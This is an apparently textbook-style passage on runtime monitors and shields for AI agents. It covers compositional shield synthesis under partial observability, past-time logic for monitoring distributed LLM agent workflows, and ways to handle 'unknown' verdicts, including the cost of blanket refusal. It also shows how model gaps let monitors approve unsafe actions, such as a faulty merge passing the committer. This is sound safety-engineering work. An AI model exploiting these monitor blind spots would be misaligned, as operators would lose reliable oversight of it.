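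*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) computes shields of this kind. The shield tracks only which states are possible, so the engineer needs to know which transitions can happen but not their probabilities. The difficulty is the number of beliefs, since each belief is a non-empty set of states. The 15-state model of the factory machine has 32,767 such sets, and a 40-state model has over a trillion, although many never arise.

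Their remedy is to split the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and compute a shield for each. Every part also includes the states just across its border. At each step, the agent may take only actions that all the smaller shields permit. These are some of the computing times, with a limit of about 28 hours:

| Task | States in the full model | One shield | Composed shields |
|---|---|---|---|
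| Maze with traps, small | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze with traps, larger | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Rover that must refuel | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Escape from a faster robot | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept a robot | 49,235 | over the limit | 4,601 s |

The larger maze has only 101 states but takes longer than some models with thousands, because the agent learns only whether it is standing on a trap or the exit. Carr and colleagues claim to handle environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could, but where they give the size of the full model, the gain is closer to fivefold.

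During training, agents without a shield broke the safety rules 3,153 times on average, while agents with either kind of shield never broke them. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 40% for the unshielded ones. The central theorem proves that no permitted action leads to an unsafe state, but it does not prove that the agent will always have a permitted action. An agent could cross into a neighbouring part and find every action blocked.

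### Events in another agent's log

Sometimes a fact hidden from the monitor is already recorded in another agent's log. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes three agents that work on a software change. One runs tests, one looks for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge the change. The tests pass, and the report reaches the committer. A later test fails, but the committer decides before the second report arrives.

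Causal Past Logic is a version of past-time temporal logic for such cases. A formula @A(φ) means that φ held at the latest event of agent A that the deciding agent could have learned about through messages. The committer's condition on the tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The full rule also requires a clean security scan, and both results must be for the version the committer is about to merge. Each message carries a count of the events known from each agent and the current values of the relevant formulas. If two reports arrive in the wrong order, the counts prevent the older one from replacing the newer.

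Bollig gives a machine-checked proof that the committer always computes the correct value for the events it could have learned about. In the example, that value is "true", so the faulty change goes through. A monitor with a central log of everything sent would have blocked it, but many distributed systems have no such log at the moment of decision.

The checks add little overhead. The merging rule adds at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and 1.2 kilobytes per message, although in a separate test the data per message grew from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

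If an agent has not sent any messages yet, any condition on its state counts as false, so the negation of that condition counts as true. A rule that blocks a merge only when the security agent has reported a critical problem would therefore permit the merge before the scan has begun. The example avoids this by requiring a report that the scan was clean. In the factory, a scheduling agent may have just sent a technician into machine 7, so the maintenance agent should require a message from the scheduler that nobody is assigned there. The scheduler should also promise to assign nobody until the machine has stopped.

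### Four responses to "unknown"

A gate that receives the verdict "unknown" still has to do something with the command.

| Response | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Lost production or an unfinished task | The uncertainty is permanent, so the machine never runs |
| Look again | Time, and sometimes another sensor | The new reading has the same blind spot |
| Ask a person | Minutes of somebody's attention | The person has no better information |
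| Act reversibly | A slower action and a way to undo it | The first step already does harm |

Refusing is the right default while the other responses are under way, provided that waiting is safe, which it was not for the boiler. As a permanent policy, refusing has a serious drawback, since 98% of refusals in the scanner example would block a harmless start.

Another look is worthwhile if it adds evidence. A second camera on the far side of the pillar adds more than ten further scans from the same place. Choosing an action for the information it provides is called active sensing, and the aim here is to find the observation that would best separate the safe states from the dangerous ones. In the escape task of Carr and colleagues, the agent can give up a move to scan the whole map while a faster robot is chasing it. Ferrando and Malvone similarly propose a monitor that can manage which facts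 it observes.

A person can provide that observation only by going to look. Suppose a supervisor walks around the pillar and misses one person in twenty, independently of the scanner. The risk falls from 0.20% to 0.01%, but the check takes perhaps two minutes, and the door has to stay locked while she walks back. If she only approves the request from a screen that shows the scanner's report, the risk stays at 0.20%. Melena's co-workers could have answered such a question honestly and been wrong, whereas a count of everyone on the shift might have revealed that he was missing.

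A reversible action can also produce evidence of a hidden hazard. If the machine has a mode too slow and weak to hurt anyone, the agent could run it in that mode for ten seconds to give a person inside time to press a stop button. Similarly, an agent could disable a database for a week and wait for complaints before deleting it. Disabling the database may still take a live website offline, so the agent should first check what the reversible step would do in every state the system could still be in.

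For the factory machine, the best order is probably to keep the power off, lock the door, look from another angle, and then send someone if the view is still poor. For a low-stakes refund, asking a person every time would cost more than an occasional mistake.

### A hazard missing from the model

All four responses begin with the verdict "unknown". If the model omits the hazard, the monitor may report "safe" instead.

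The shield for machine 7 permitted a dangerous start because its model left out the conveyor to machine 8. A monitor based on certainty would make the same mistake. While someone clears a jam on the conveyor, every execution in the model that fits the observations is still safe, so the monitor reports that starting machine 7 is safe. In Bollig's logic, what an observer knows is guaranteed to be true only if the model contains the real execution.

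Monitors that use probabilities have the same problem. A state missing from the model has a probability of zero, and it stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the weight of each new piece of evidence. More scans of machine 7 only make the monitor more confident. Skurka and colleagues' intervals do not help, because their method assumes the engineer already knows which states and transitions exist. Carr and colleagues warn that a shielded agent may break its safety rules if the model's transitions differ from the real ones.

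Except for refusal, the responses would fail even if someone used them. A second camera would point at machine 7, and the supervisor would check the same machine. A slow start could still move the conveyor. Refusing would protect the worker, but the model contains no reason to refuse this start and not the others.

An engineer could add a catch-all state for anything the model omits and give it a probability of, say, 0.1%. Scans of machine 7 provide no evidence about that state, so its probability would stay near 0.1% before every start, and the monitor could not use it to tell dangerous starts from safe ones.

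A monitor can detect some gaps in its model. If the model rules out an observation, the set of possible states becomes empty. For example, the scanner may find a person in a machine whose only door has been locked since the last complete check, which could mean there is another way in. The monitor should then stop the machine and raise an alarm. The jam on the conveyor triggers no alarm, because every reading from machine 7 is ordinary.
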